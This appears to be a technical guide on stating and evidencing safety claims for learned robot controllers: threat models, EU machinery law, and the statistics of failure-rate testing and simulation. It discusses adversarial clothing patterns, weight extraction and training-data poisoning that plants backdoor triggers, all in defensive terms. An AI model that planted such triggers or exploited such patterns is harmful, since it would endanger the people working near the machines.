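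Brakes wear in much the same way each year, so a year without brake failures is evidence about the next year. Attacks may be absent for a year only because nobody has found the pattern. If someone finds it and posts a video, q can rise within a day at every site that runs the same weights. Attackers also repeat what works, so one failure makes the next more likely.

Some crimes have fairly steady rates, which insurers use to price burglary cover. Those rates come from many people acting separately, using familiar methods against varied targets. When a whole fleet shares one control policy, a single newly discovered attack can affect every machine in it. An owner might reasonably use past incidents to decide how many guards to hire, but those incidents can't show that the control policy will meet its failure-rate target next year.

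### Threat models for controllers

It is prudent to assume that the adversary knows the policy's weights, because anyone who can buy or borrow the robot can query its policy. Doran, in *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications*, describes extraction attacks, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's parameters from its answers to repeated queries.

The threat model should describe the adversary's changes in physical terms where possible. An adversary who can alter every pixel the policy receives has probably already broken into the robot's computer. A printed vest changes only part of the image, but it stays in view as the robot approaches.

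Doran discusses classifiers, which process one input at a time, whereas small changes to a controller's inputs can add up over an encounter. Suppose the robot uses an estimate of a person's speed to predict where they will be, and the adversary can bias that estimate by 0.1 metres per second. Without a correction, the prediction is wrong by 0.1 metres after one second and by 0.5 metres after five. The worst-case claim therefore needs a time horizon as well as a limit on each disturbance.

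An adversary with a laser pointer, unlike a printed pattern, can react to what the robot does. This makes no difference to a claim that covers every sequence of disturbances within the limits, because anything the adversary does is one of those sequences. It matters if the claim includes a probability, for example over random sensor noise, because an adversary who can see the noise can wait until it makes failure more likely.

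A threat model should also state what it excludes. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested language models that judge commands to industrial controllers. In their threat model, an operator, an automated agent or an attacker may submit a command whose safety depends on machine readings that the language model lacks. They exclude network attacks, physical access and denial-of-service attacks, and they assume that the controller and its hardware interlocks work as specified.

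### Attacks on training data and model files

An attacker who changes the policy makes any claim about the old policy irrelevant. If A is the set of alterations that the attacker could make unnoticed, and π_a is the policy after alteration a, the developer needs

F(x; π_a) = 0, for every x in X and every a in A

For model files, making A empty is usually easiest. The developer cryptographically signs the approved file, and the robot loads only files with a valid signature. The claim is then that nobody without the signing key can make the robot run different weights.

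A signature does not help if the attacker corrupted the training data, because the developer will sign the resulting policy. Doran lists ways to corrupt the data, such as mislabelling images or changing how many images a category contains, and knows of no public dataset with even primitive protection. Tests drawn from the operating distribution will also miss a backdoor if the attacker chose a trigger that never occurs in normal use.

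Developers can record who supplied and labelled each item, and have a second person check the labels. That might support a claim that no single contractor can alter more than 0.1% of the labels unnoticed. They would still have to show that altering 0.1% is not enough to plant a trigger, which is much harder.

### The security levels of IEC 62443

The IEC 62443 security standards rank protection by the capability of the attacker:

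| Security level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate violations by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate violations by sophisticated means, with moderate resources, skills in industrial control and moderate motivation |
| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation |

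These security levels don't specify frequencies, so they can't be converted into SILs. The same SIL 2 braking function might need security level 1 in a locked plant and level 3 in a building open to the public. Levels 2 to 4 resemble worst-case claims about every attacker up to a stated capability. A developer can use the descriptions of these levels when writing a threat model.

The levels are less useful for judging how the policy responds to a printed pattern. The requirements behind them cover matters such as access control, data flow and software integrity, and a robot could meet them all and still fail to detect the vest. An attack also gets easier once somebody has published it, because anyone with a printer can copy a pattern that might have taken a specialist and plenty of computing power to find. The threat model should assume the capability needed to copy an attack.

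### Forms for the two claims

A distributional claim needs five entries:

| Entry | Example for the robot |
|---|---|
| Operating distribution | Encounters on both shifts at one warehouse, as logged from January to June |
| Version | Policy 4.2, identified by a checksum of its weights, with the named sensors, brakes and speed limit |
| Failure definition | The robot is still moving when it touches a person |
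| Rate | Fewer than 10⁻⁶ per operating hour, at 10 encounters per hour |
| Confidence | 95%, with the statistical method named |

The version entry has to identify the exact weights, because repeating the training may produce a different policy. Doran trained a network twice on the same handwritten digits, using two similar computers. He reports that recognition rates stay similar in such repeats, but the two networks made different mistakes. So a failure rate measured on the policy from one training run may not apply to the policy from the next.

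A worst-case claim also needs a version, and these entries:

| Entry | Example for the robot |
|---|---|
| Input set | One person in any clothing, walking at up to 2 metres per second, who comes into view at least 4.5 metres away |
| Disturbance bounds | Distance readings wrong by at most 5 centimetres; brakes that slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second |
| Threat model | The adversary knows the weights and can print any pattern on clothing, but cannot touch the robot or its files |
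| Property | The robot has stopped before the person is within half a metre |
| Time horizon | From the person's appearance until they leave, up to 20 seconds |

Before looking for a proof, the developer should check that at least one policy could satisfy the claim. Taukoor and colleagues prove that no model can reliably get both answers right when two situations produce identical inputs but need opposite answers. The robot's sensors give the same readings whether or not somebody is standing behind a shelf, so the policy has to drive in a way that is safe in both cases.

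Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second and takes 0.2 seconds to react. It covers 1.4 metres before it stops, while the person walks 2.4 metres towards it. Adding the sensor error and the half-metre clearance gives 4.35 metres, so the claim is feasible for a person who appears 4.5 metres away. Training cannot make it true for someone who steps out 3 metres away. If the owner limits the robot to 1 metre per second near shelves, the required distance falls to 2.4 metres.

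### Two badly stated claims

**"The policy is 99.9% robust."** Suppose this means that the policy recognised the person in 9,990 of 10,000 altered images. If it failed dangerously in 0.1% of encounters, its failure rate would be 10,000 times the robot's target. As a worst-case claim about those images, the statement is false, because the policy failed to recognise the person in ten of them.

The percentage also depends on the mix of test cases. Taukoor and colleagues used 50 cases, of which 33 called for denying a command. When they gave the models only the text of each command, one model allowed every command and scored 34%, while another denied every command and scored 66%. Neither distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones, and their scores would have been swapped if 33 of the cases had called for allowing the command instead. A tester could likewise raise the 99.9% figure by adding easy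 images.

It is more accurate to say, "With 95% confidence, policy 4.2 misses the person in at most 0.17% of images produced by this alteration procedure." This is a distributional claim about altered images, and we can infer little from it about encounters.

**"The risk of an adversarial attack is below 10⁻⁹ per encounter."** This figure measures how often the pattern appears by chance, so it belongs in the distributional claim. The claim about attacks should read: "For every pattern printed on clothing, within the stated bounds, policy 4.2 stops the robot before the person is within half a metre." The chequered vest makes this claim false, so the developer has to change the policy or add another way to stop the robot.

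### What European law asks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Older guides may give the original date of 14 January, which the *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) changed. Annex III requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation".

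This is closer to a worst-case requirement than to a rate, because it covers a set of attempts and sets no acceptable number of successful attacks. But the duty applies only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", and the European Union explains in the preamble that manufacturers should take "proportionate measures". The manufacturer therefore has to decide which attempts are foreseeable and defend that decision, and it would be hard to call the vest unforeseeable once somebody has published the chequered pattern.

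The regulation deals separately with people who adapt without meaning harm. Manufacturers must design for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For attacks on files, they must identify the software and data critical to compliance and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The robot's weights seem to qualify, but it is less clear whether this duty covers the training data on a developer's server, because the section concerns the design of the machine.

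Stricter rules apply to safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and to machines with such systems built in. Their manufacturers must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, rather than rely on self-certification. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not let it act outside its defined task and movement space, which is a worst-case property. The manufacturer must also be able to correct the machine at all times and must prevent changes during learning that could create a hazard.

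The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A policy that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly fits the term, but it is debatable whether a policy with fixed weights does. A developer with a fixed-weight policy should ask a notified body early.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have added its own duties for high-risk systems. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, those duties do not apply to machinery directly. The European Commission must instead write them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French organisation that works on occupational risks. The amendment's preamble, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), lists vulnerability to third-party attacks among the risks that the AI Act's requirements address.

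*Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, an opinion article in Social Europe, criticises the gap this leaves in AI-specific safety rules. EUROGIP points out that the regulation's essential safety requirements still apply in full, including the one on malicious attempts.

### Two objections

A worst-case claim covers only the adversaries in its threat model, so it can hold even if an adversary outside that model could defeat any policy. For example, no policy can prevent someone with a forklift from pushing the robot into a crowd. Some engineers object that worst-case claims are impossible to meet because some adversary always wins, but this objection rules out only a claim of safety against every adversary.

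Designers of fault-tolerant computers have long worked within such limits. Rushby describes designs that withstand arbitrary faults, in which a broken computer may send any data to any other computer, but only up to a fixed number of these faults. Four computers can withstand one arbitrary fault or, if arranged differently, three crashes but no other kind of fault.

If each computer independently crashes with probability 10⁻³ during a mission, the worst-case design fails when two crash, which has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶. The crash-only design almost never fails from crashes, but a single arbitrary fault makes it fail. The worst-case design is therefore safer once each computer's chance of an arbitrary fault exceeds about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and much safer if an attacker can take over one.

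The objection is stronger for learned vision, because a developer may be unable to prove any claim that covers every printed pattern. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that cannot meet the regulation's objectives because of the state of the art must come as close to them as possible. For the robot, that might mean driving more slowly, or using a sensor that measures distance whatever people are wearing. The developer should write the threat model before seeing the evidence, to avoid narrowing the model until the proof works.

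Some hazards need a worst-case claim, even if attacks are rare and security staff are responsible for preventing them. Ordinary causes probably do account for most accidents, security staff are well placed to protect model files, and IEC 61508 leaves most security measures to other standards. But security staff cannot know which patterns fool the policy, and only the developer can retrain the policy or redesign the robot. The developer also can't promise that attacks will stay rare.

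Leaving an attack to security staff makes more sense when the attack does not exploit the policy. Someone who can reach a brake cable can cut it on any machine, with or without a learned policy, so the remedy is to keep people away from the cable. The vest, by contrast, is dangerous only because of what the policy learned.

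## Showing a failure rate by testing and operation

A developer can support a failure-rate claim by running the policy in ordinary conditions and counting dangerous failures. If the policy is much better than its target, the count will usually be zero, so the developer needs to know how much a run without failures proves.

### How long the run must be

Suppose each encounter fails with the same probability p, whatever happened in earlier encounters. Statisticians call a series of trials like this a Bernoulli process. The chance that n encounters all pass is

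P(no failures in n encounters) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p were exactly the robot's target of 10⁻⁷, this chance would fall to 5% after about 30 million encounters, and for any larger p it would be lower. A policy that misses the target therefore has at most a 5% chance of completing 30 million encounters without a failure, which is what "95% confidence" means here. In general, setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p.

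For a function that runs continuously, the equivalent model is a Poisson process, in which failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives T ≈ 3/λ, and setting it to 0.01, for 99% confidence, gives T ≈ 4.6/λ.

The table applies these formulas to the highest hourly failure rate in each SIL. The columns for no failures match figures that Ladkin and Littlewood published, and the last column comes from the same Poisson model.

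| SIL | Failures per hour below | Hours for 95% confidence, no failures | Hours for 99% confidence, no failures | Hours for 95% confidence, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million |

For functions that act only on demand, showing with 95% confidence that a function meets its SIL target takes about 30 demands without a failure at SIL 1, 300 at SIL 2, 3,000 at SIL 3 and 30,000 at SIL 4.

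Showing with 95% confidence that the robot meets its target of 10⁻⁶ per hour takes 3 million hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night would take about 3.4 years, or 5.3 years for 99% confidence. If the brakes, scanner and computer account for 6 × 10⁻⁷ of the target, the policy's failure rate can be at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing that lower rate with 95% confidence would take 7.5 million hours, or about 8.6 years with the same fleet.

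The test is also hard to pass. A policy with half the target failure rate has only a 22% chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a policy would need a true failure rate nearly 30 times lower than the target.

### When a failure occurs

After one failure, the developer needs a longer run, in which a policy that misses the target would have at most a 5% chance of failing no more than once:

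e^(−λT) × (1 + λT) = 0.05

The solution is λT ≈ 4.7, so the robots need 4.7 million hours in total, which adds two years for the fleet of 100.

The developer has to choose between the two tests before starting, because keeping both options open lowers the confidence. Suppose the developer plans to stop at 3 million hours if there are no failures, and to continue to 4.7 million if there is one. A policy exactly at the target could then pass either way, with a total chance of about 7.6%. The confidence is therefore 92%, although each test by itself would give 95%.

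The longer test also assumes that the developer doesn't change the policy after the failure, but most would retrain it. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends treating repaired software as a new program and counting only the failure-free time since the last repair. A repair can introduce a new fault, and the earlier record can't be used to bound how often that fault will cause failures. Under this rule, a developer who retrains the policy after 2.9 million hours would have to restart the count from zero.

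### Converting a pass rate

Test reports often give a pass rate per encounter, which isn't comparable with a target in failures per hour. Suppose the robot passes 300 encounters out of 300. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1% of encounters. The conversion is

failures per hour = encounters per hour × failure probability per encounter

With 10 encounters an hour, a bound of 1% allows 0.1 failures an hour, or one every ten hours, which is 100,000 times the target of 10⁻⁶. The test has ruled out a very bad policy, but the developer needs 30 million passes to reach the target. With 3 million, the bound would still be 10⁻⁵ failures an hour.

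A required failure rate looks more impressive when it is stated for a smaller unit. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* converts a target for flight-control software, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, into a rate per input. If the software handles ten inputs a second, its failure probability can be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

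The conversion works only if each kind of encounter is as common in the tests as in real operation. Burton notes that a plain count of failures treats all inputs as equally likely, and recommends test sets that are representative but also good at exposing failures. Those aims conflict when the developer wants to measure a rate, because adding hard cases makes them more common in the tests than in operation. The developer could keep two test sets, a random sample for measuring the rate and a collection of hard cases for finding faults.

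### Whether a learned policy meets the conditions

Ladkin and Littlewood list conditions that must hold before anyone uses these formulas. Future inputs must have the same distribution as the recorded ones, the failure probability must stay constant, the software must keep effectively no memory from one run to the next, and the operator must detect every failure. They want these conditions documented in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

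**The same distribution.** "Same" here means identical, as an example from Ladkin and Littlewood shows. A particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job and lets an engineer inspect its internal data. The supplier leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating record because they seem irrelevant to a customer. If the customer's plant occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there, even though all the other inputs match the record.

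A trained network can have such triggers even if nobody designed them, as the chequered pattern illustrates. An engineer can ask a supplier whether software has a maintenance mode, but nobody has a list of the patterns that a network misreads.

Recorded encounters that nearly match future ones are not enough to show a very low failure rate. If 0.1% of future encounters differ from the recorded ones, the failure probability can rise by as much as 10⁻³, which is 10,000 times the robot's target.

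Ladkin and Littlewood take a stricter view when they discuss a supplier with 100 million hours of logs for an operating system. Each run, from start-up to shutdown, is a practically unique sequence of inputs, so they conclude that the bound would apply to future use only if exactly the recorded sequences recurred. This seems too strong, because the bound applies to two samples from the same distribution even if they have no sequence in common. But they are right that nobody could confirm from such sparse data that past and future inputs have the same distribution. The robot's developer can compare walking speeds and lighting between an old warehouse and a new one, but not a feature that nobody recorded.

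The bound assumes a constant failure probability. Fixing the policy's weights helps keep it constant, but the rate still changes as lenses get dirty, seasons pass and staff change their habits. If the rate changes during the test, the bound still holds for the average rate over the test period. The developer can apply it to a later period only if conditions occur in the same proportions as they did in the test. A policy that keeps learning in service changes its own failure rate, so its past operating hours don't give a bound on its future rate.

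**No memory between runs.** Some policies compute each action from only the current sensor reading, while others also store earlier readings, for instance to follow a person who passes behind a pillar. Ladkin and Littlewood accept memory within a run if the software starts every run from a known state, because the whole sequence of readings then counts as one input. Restarting the software doesn't guarantee a known state. They report that Linux deliberately leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up because its random-number generator needs the leftover data. The robot's developer could clear the policy's memory after each encounter and log each reset.

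Clearing the memory doesn't make the encounters independent, because the same people appear in many of them. If 50 people work in the warehouse, 30 million encounters are an average of 600,000 with each person. These encounters provide a lot of evidence about those 50 people, but very little about the next person hired, who may use a wheelchair. For failures that depend on who the person is, the sample size is 50. The 3/n rule then shows only that the share of new people for whom the policy always fails is at most about 6%, and even this assumes that the 50 are typical of future staff.

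The bound assumes **perfect failure detection**, but people who would report a broken leg may not report a bruised one. If the fleet's logs catch only half of all dangerous failures, the developer needs twice as many failure-free hours to support the same bound. Ladkin and Littlewood warn that one failure can mask another. If a robot's battery cuts out just as the policy steers towards somebody, the log may record only a battery fault. Someone therefore has to review every unplanned stop as well as every collision.

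Ladkin and Littlewood also require strong evidence that no unrecorded factor influenced the results. In one assessment, a developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and said its software did not use them. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

A learned policy is more likely to have a hidden dependence, because training can make it rely on any cue that helped in the training data. If everybody in those data wore a reflective jacket, the policy may have learned to detect jackets, and a trial in which everybody wears one would not reveal this. The developer can copy the assessors' method by removing one cue at a time and repeating the test, but this misses any cue that nobody suspects.

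### Targets too low to test

For much lower targets, testing would take too long to be practical. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software statistically. Their example was a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, or an average of one failure per 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would still be too little data for a good estimate.

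Their argument is about failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they call the ultrareliable region. The robot's target of 10⁻⁶ per hour is outside this region, and testing a fleet of 100 robots for 3.4 years is slow and expensive but possible. The same fleet would need about 34 years for SIL 3 and 342 years for SIL 4.

Butler and Finelli also examine whether developers could show a failure rate from the trend in failures as they remove bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, reaching a failure rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed.

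Littlewood found similarly diminishing returns in data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the software less.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a conclusion parallel to that of Butler and Finelli, also in 1993. As Littlewood summarises it, software that has run for t₀ hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. One way to derive this is to assume that all failure rates were equally plausible before the test. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then

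P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, the fleet of 100 robots would have a 77% chance of getting through the next year without one. An assessor with good prior reasons to expect a low failure rate could justify a higher probability.

These limits apply to what anyone can demonstrate before putting a system into service. Littlewood notes that some systems have proved extremely reliable in use, and that the service records of recent civil aircraft confirmed their makers' advance claims. But the makers had relied on engineering judgement, and Littlewood adds that equally competent engineers have been badly wrong, as with the Ariane 5 rocket.

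Testing can be practical for a less demanding target, such as the one set for the software-based shutdown system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system was originally meant to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. According to Littlewood, assessors decided that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, which was acceptable once engineers had re-examined the safety case for the whole plant. After the system was licensed, engineers ran the kind of test needed to support the original target, which requires 46,000 demands without failure for 99% confidence. Such a test is practical for a shutdown system because engineers can present the demands one after another instead of waiting years for real emergencies.

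Butler and Finelli accept that quick tests help when a system rarely receives inputs in service. If each simulated encounter took a tenth of a second, the robot's 30 million encounters would take about 35 days, but the resulting failure rate would apply to the simulator.

Levy and Perl (2026) try to get a very low bound from fewer tests. In *Bounding the Black Box*, they suggest that a public authority should set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and that a statistical tool should then check whether a network stays within that probability over that range. The tool makes small random changes to an input and, after each change, records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to these scores, rescaling them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would exceed a chosen level of confidence.

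The tool can therefore give a failure probability even if no failure occurred in the sample. But the estimate depends on the curve being accurate far beyond the observed scores, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always fit it. They cite a comparison on networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for exact calculation, in which the estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities. This is encouraging for small networks, but it doesn't show that the curve is accurate at one failure in ten million for a large one. Random changes to an image are not a sample of warehouse encounters, and Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks.

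### Retraining and new sites

Learned policies change often, so the rule of starting again after each repair makes it hard to accumulate enough hours. Suppose the developer retrains the policy every month. The 100 robots accumulate about 73,000 hours between updates, so a month without failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 / 73,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 41 times the target. To collect 3 million hours in a month, the developer would need more than 4,000 robots.

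After retraining, the developer could reasonably keep the old policy's hours, instead of starting from zero, if the new policy chose the same action as the old one for every recorded sensor reading. The new policy would then have produced the same clean record. But retraining usually changes many actions slightly, and after the first difference the recorded readings no longer show what would have happened next. The comparison also proves little if the developer trained the new policy on the same records, because it may match the old policy more closely on them than in future encounters.

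With ordinary software, a developer can sometimes argue that a repair affects only one module. Retraining may change all of a network's weights, which rules out that argument. Developers who want to keep counting their past hours of testing and operation as evidence should therefore update rarely, and test a new policy thoroughly before replacing the old one.

A new site changes the operating distribution even if the policy stays the same. Littlewood points out that a program's reliability is its reliability in a particular environment, and wrote in 2000 that no method could predict reliability in one environment from test results in another. The operating hours from the first warehouse show that the policy can work well, but they don't bound its failure rate in the second.

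Pooling the hours from several sites doesn't solve this. Suppose many warehouses together log 3 million failure-free hours, and one of them contributes 150,000. The pooled bound is 10⁻⁶ per hour, but that warehouse's own bound is 3 / 150,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. The pooled bound is valid for an owner who operates all the warehouses in the same proportions, but not for someone who works at only one.

### From errors in images to failures of a system

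Machine-learning engineers usually measure errors per image, so a developer may want to calculate the system's failure rate from these errors. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The system is allowed to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. Its network examines 12 images during an approach, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six.

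The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If m is the chance of a miss in each image, and misses are independent, then

P(system misses the sign) = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With m = 0.1, this comes to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The highest value of m that meets the limit is about 0.124. A network that misses one image in ten thus seems good enough for a system that may miss one sign in 5,000.

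Pai acknowledges that the misses are not independent, because successive video frames show nearly the same scene. This dependence can greatly increase the failure rate. Suppose the sun is behind the sign in 5% of approaches, and the network misses 90% of the images in those approaches and about 6% in the others. Its average miss rate is still 10%, but the system now fails in nearly every approach with the sun behind the sign. These failures make up about 5% of all approaches, which is 250 times the limit.

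Pai defends using the formula to set requirements, but says that verification must use realistic, correlated data. The developer therefore has to test whole approaches as well as meet the limit of 0.1 per image. Each approach counts as one trial, however many images it contains, so by the 3/n rule, 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would support the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per approach with 95% confidence.

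Correlation also weakens the argument for using two different recognition programs. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program developed in a given way fails on input x. If two teams work independently, the chance that both programs fail on an input from the operating distribution is

P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

Multiplying the two failure probabilities leaves out the variance term, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose 1% of obstacles are hard, and each program misses a tenth of those and none of the others. Each program then misses one obstacle in 1,000, and multiplying those rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that both miss the same obstacle. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000.

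Experiments have found this effect. Butler and Finelli describe a study by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood adds that such experiments find some gain in reliability from combining versions, but nobody has a convincing way to tell how large it is in a particular case.

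A short test can't show whether programs fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail 10⁻⁵ times an hour. If they failed independently, two would fail together about 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour. If the real rate were 10⁻⁷ an hour, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

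This is a difficulty for a proposal to use learned obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, set a limit of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour and judge that a single channel based on machine learning cannot meet it. They pair a neural network with conventional image processing, and the pair reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. Three such pairs feed a voter, which accepts "no obstacle" only if all three agree. By their calculation, this design meets the limit for trains at up to 120 km/h, even with cameras alone.

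They recommend different methods for the two channels and propose a statistical test of whether the channels fail independently. To test the network itself, they divide the images it recognises as obstacles into classes, then draw random obstacle images until every class has appeared at least once. This helps to show that the test has exercised the whole network. The test can still miss a kind of obstacle that is not in the image database.

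The calculation has two weak points. First, Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the conventional software has no systematic faults left, because they require its developers to follow SIL 4 methods. Critics of IEC 61508 reject this inference from how software was developed to how well it performs. Second, fog can impair several cameras at once, although the design relies on sensors to detect when their own performance has degraded. Adding radar or laser sensors, as Gleirscher and colleagues suggest, would make joint failures less likely.

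In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a longer account of the work, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) call the freight-train design certifiable today but consider trustworthy safety assurance for driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible. The low-speed freight case is plausible if the channels are nearly independent. To confirm this independence directly, engineers would have to observe joint failures, which at the required failure rate could take as long as testing the complete system.

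### Reading a fleet's operating record

Once a fleet is in service, its owner can compare its record with that of human drivers. Suppose 100 robots run continuously for a year, a total of 876,000 hours, and hit two people. The estimated rate is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour. With only two collisions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁶, so the robots may be meeting their target or missing it by as much as a factor of eight.

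Suppose also that forklift trucks with human drivers hit ten people in the same number of hours. The robots' collision rate is 20% of the forklifts' rate, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 94%. The robots appear safer, but the owner can't tell whether they are slightly or vastly safer.

The interval also doesn't show whether the comparison is fair. Robots that work in quiet aisles will look safer than they are when compared with forklifts in a crowded loading bay. Differences in recording matter too, because the robots will look worse if their bumpers record every touch while drivers report only injuries. The owner should compare the two in the same areas and shifts, and count only collisions that would be recorded for both, such as those causing injuries that need medical treatment.

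Even a fair comparison can hide a repeatable failure. For example, the policy might hit anyone who kneels behind a pallet in a robot's path, and both people might have been doing so. If someone kneels there in one encounter in four million, the policy would cause about two collisions a year. The fleet's average would still be far better than the forklifts', but almost all of the risk would fall on the few employees who kneel to check stock.

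Because the failure is systematic, one well-documented collision is enough reason for the owner to keep robots out of those aisles until the developer has fixed the policy. A fleet's safety report should therefore give both the overall failure rate and the circumstances of each dangerous failure.

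## Reaching lower rates with simulation and prior evidence

A developer who cannot wait years for a fleet's operating record can simulate encounters or argue from earlier evidence that a high failure rate was unlikely to begin with. Either approach can reduce the operating hours needed to support a claim, but each adds an assumption that needs justification.

Plain simulation, also known as Monte Carlo simulation, draws encounters at random from the operating distribution, runs the policy in each and counts the failures. If the failure probability is p and the developer makes n runs, then

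relative error of the estimate ≈ 1 / √(np)

Here np is the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. That takes 10⁸ runs for a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and 10⁹ runs for the robot's target of 10⁻⁷ per encounter. At a tenth of a second per run, one computer would need about three years to complete the 10⁹ runs. The zero-failure bound requires only 30 million runs, but the developer can't use it to estimate the failure rate or learn what causes the failures.

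### Importance sampling

Nearly all of those runs are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so:

1. Choose a sampling distribution q in which the suspected dangerous encounters are common.
2. Draw n encounters from q and run the policy in each.
3. Give each encounter x the weight W(x) = D(x) / q(x), where D(x) is its probability in the operating distribution.
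4. Add up the weights of the encounters that ended in failure, and divide by n.

As a formula,

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), for xᵢ ~ q

Suppose somebody steps out from behind a shelf in one encounter in 100,000, and the developer suspects that the policy fails when this happens. The developer makes 20,000 runs and has somebody step out in half of them. Each of those 10,000 runs has a weight of 10⁻⁵ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. If 100 of them end in failure and no other run does, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 20,000 = 10⁻⁷. The error is about 10%, and plain simulation would need 50,000 times as many runs to match it.

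The method goes wrong when the sampler misses one of the ways the policy can fail. Suppose the policy also hits everyone who kneels behind a pallet, and someone does so in one encounter in four million. The true failure probability is then 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the simulator never produces a kneeling person, extra runs will not correct the estimate.

If the 10,000 ordinary runs can include kneeling people at their natural frequency, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated studies is correct. But only about one study in 400 would include a kneeling person, and that study would put the failure probability near 10⁻⁴. The other 399 would put it at about 10⁻⁷, with an apparent error of 10%, so an unbiased method can give an answer that is nearly always too low.

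Long encounters are also difficult to sample, because the weight of an encounter is the product of one ratio for every time step at which the sampler changes somebody's behaviour. If the sampler doubles the probability of each of 50 movements, the weight is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. With many altered steps, the weights vary so much that a few runs determine the estimate, so a good sampler changes behaviour at only a few time steps.

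*Subset simulation* avoids weights by splitting a rare event into a sequence of more common ones, which *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes as easier to estimate. For example, one encounter in ten might bring the robot within a metre of a person, one in ten of those within 70 centimetres, and so on. Seven such steps give a probability of 10⁻⁷, and the developer can estimate each step with a few thousand runs. The method works well if near misses lead towards the failures. It would probably miss the chequered pattern, because the robot keeps a safe distance from everyone until it meets the pattern.

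### Simulated traffic that learns to cause crashes

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to self-driving cars. They built simulated traffic from recordings of human drivers and trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. At all other times the surrounding cars drove normally, which kept the importance weights manageable.

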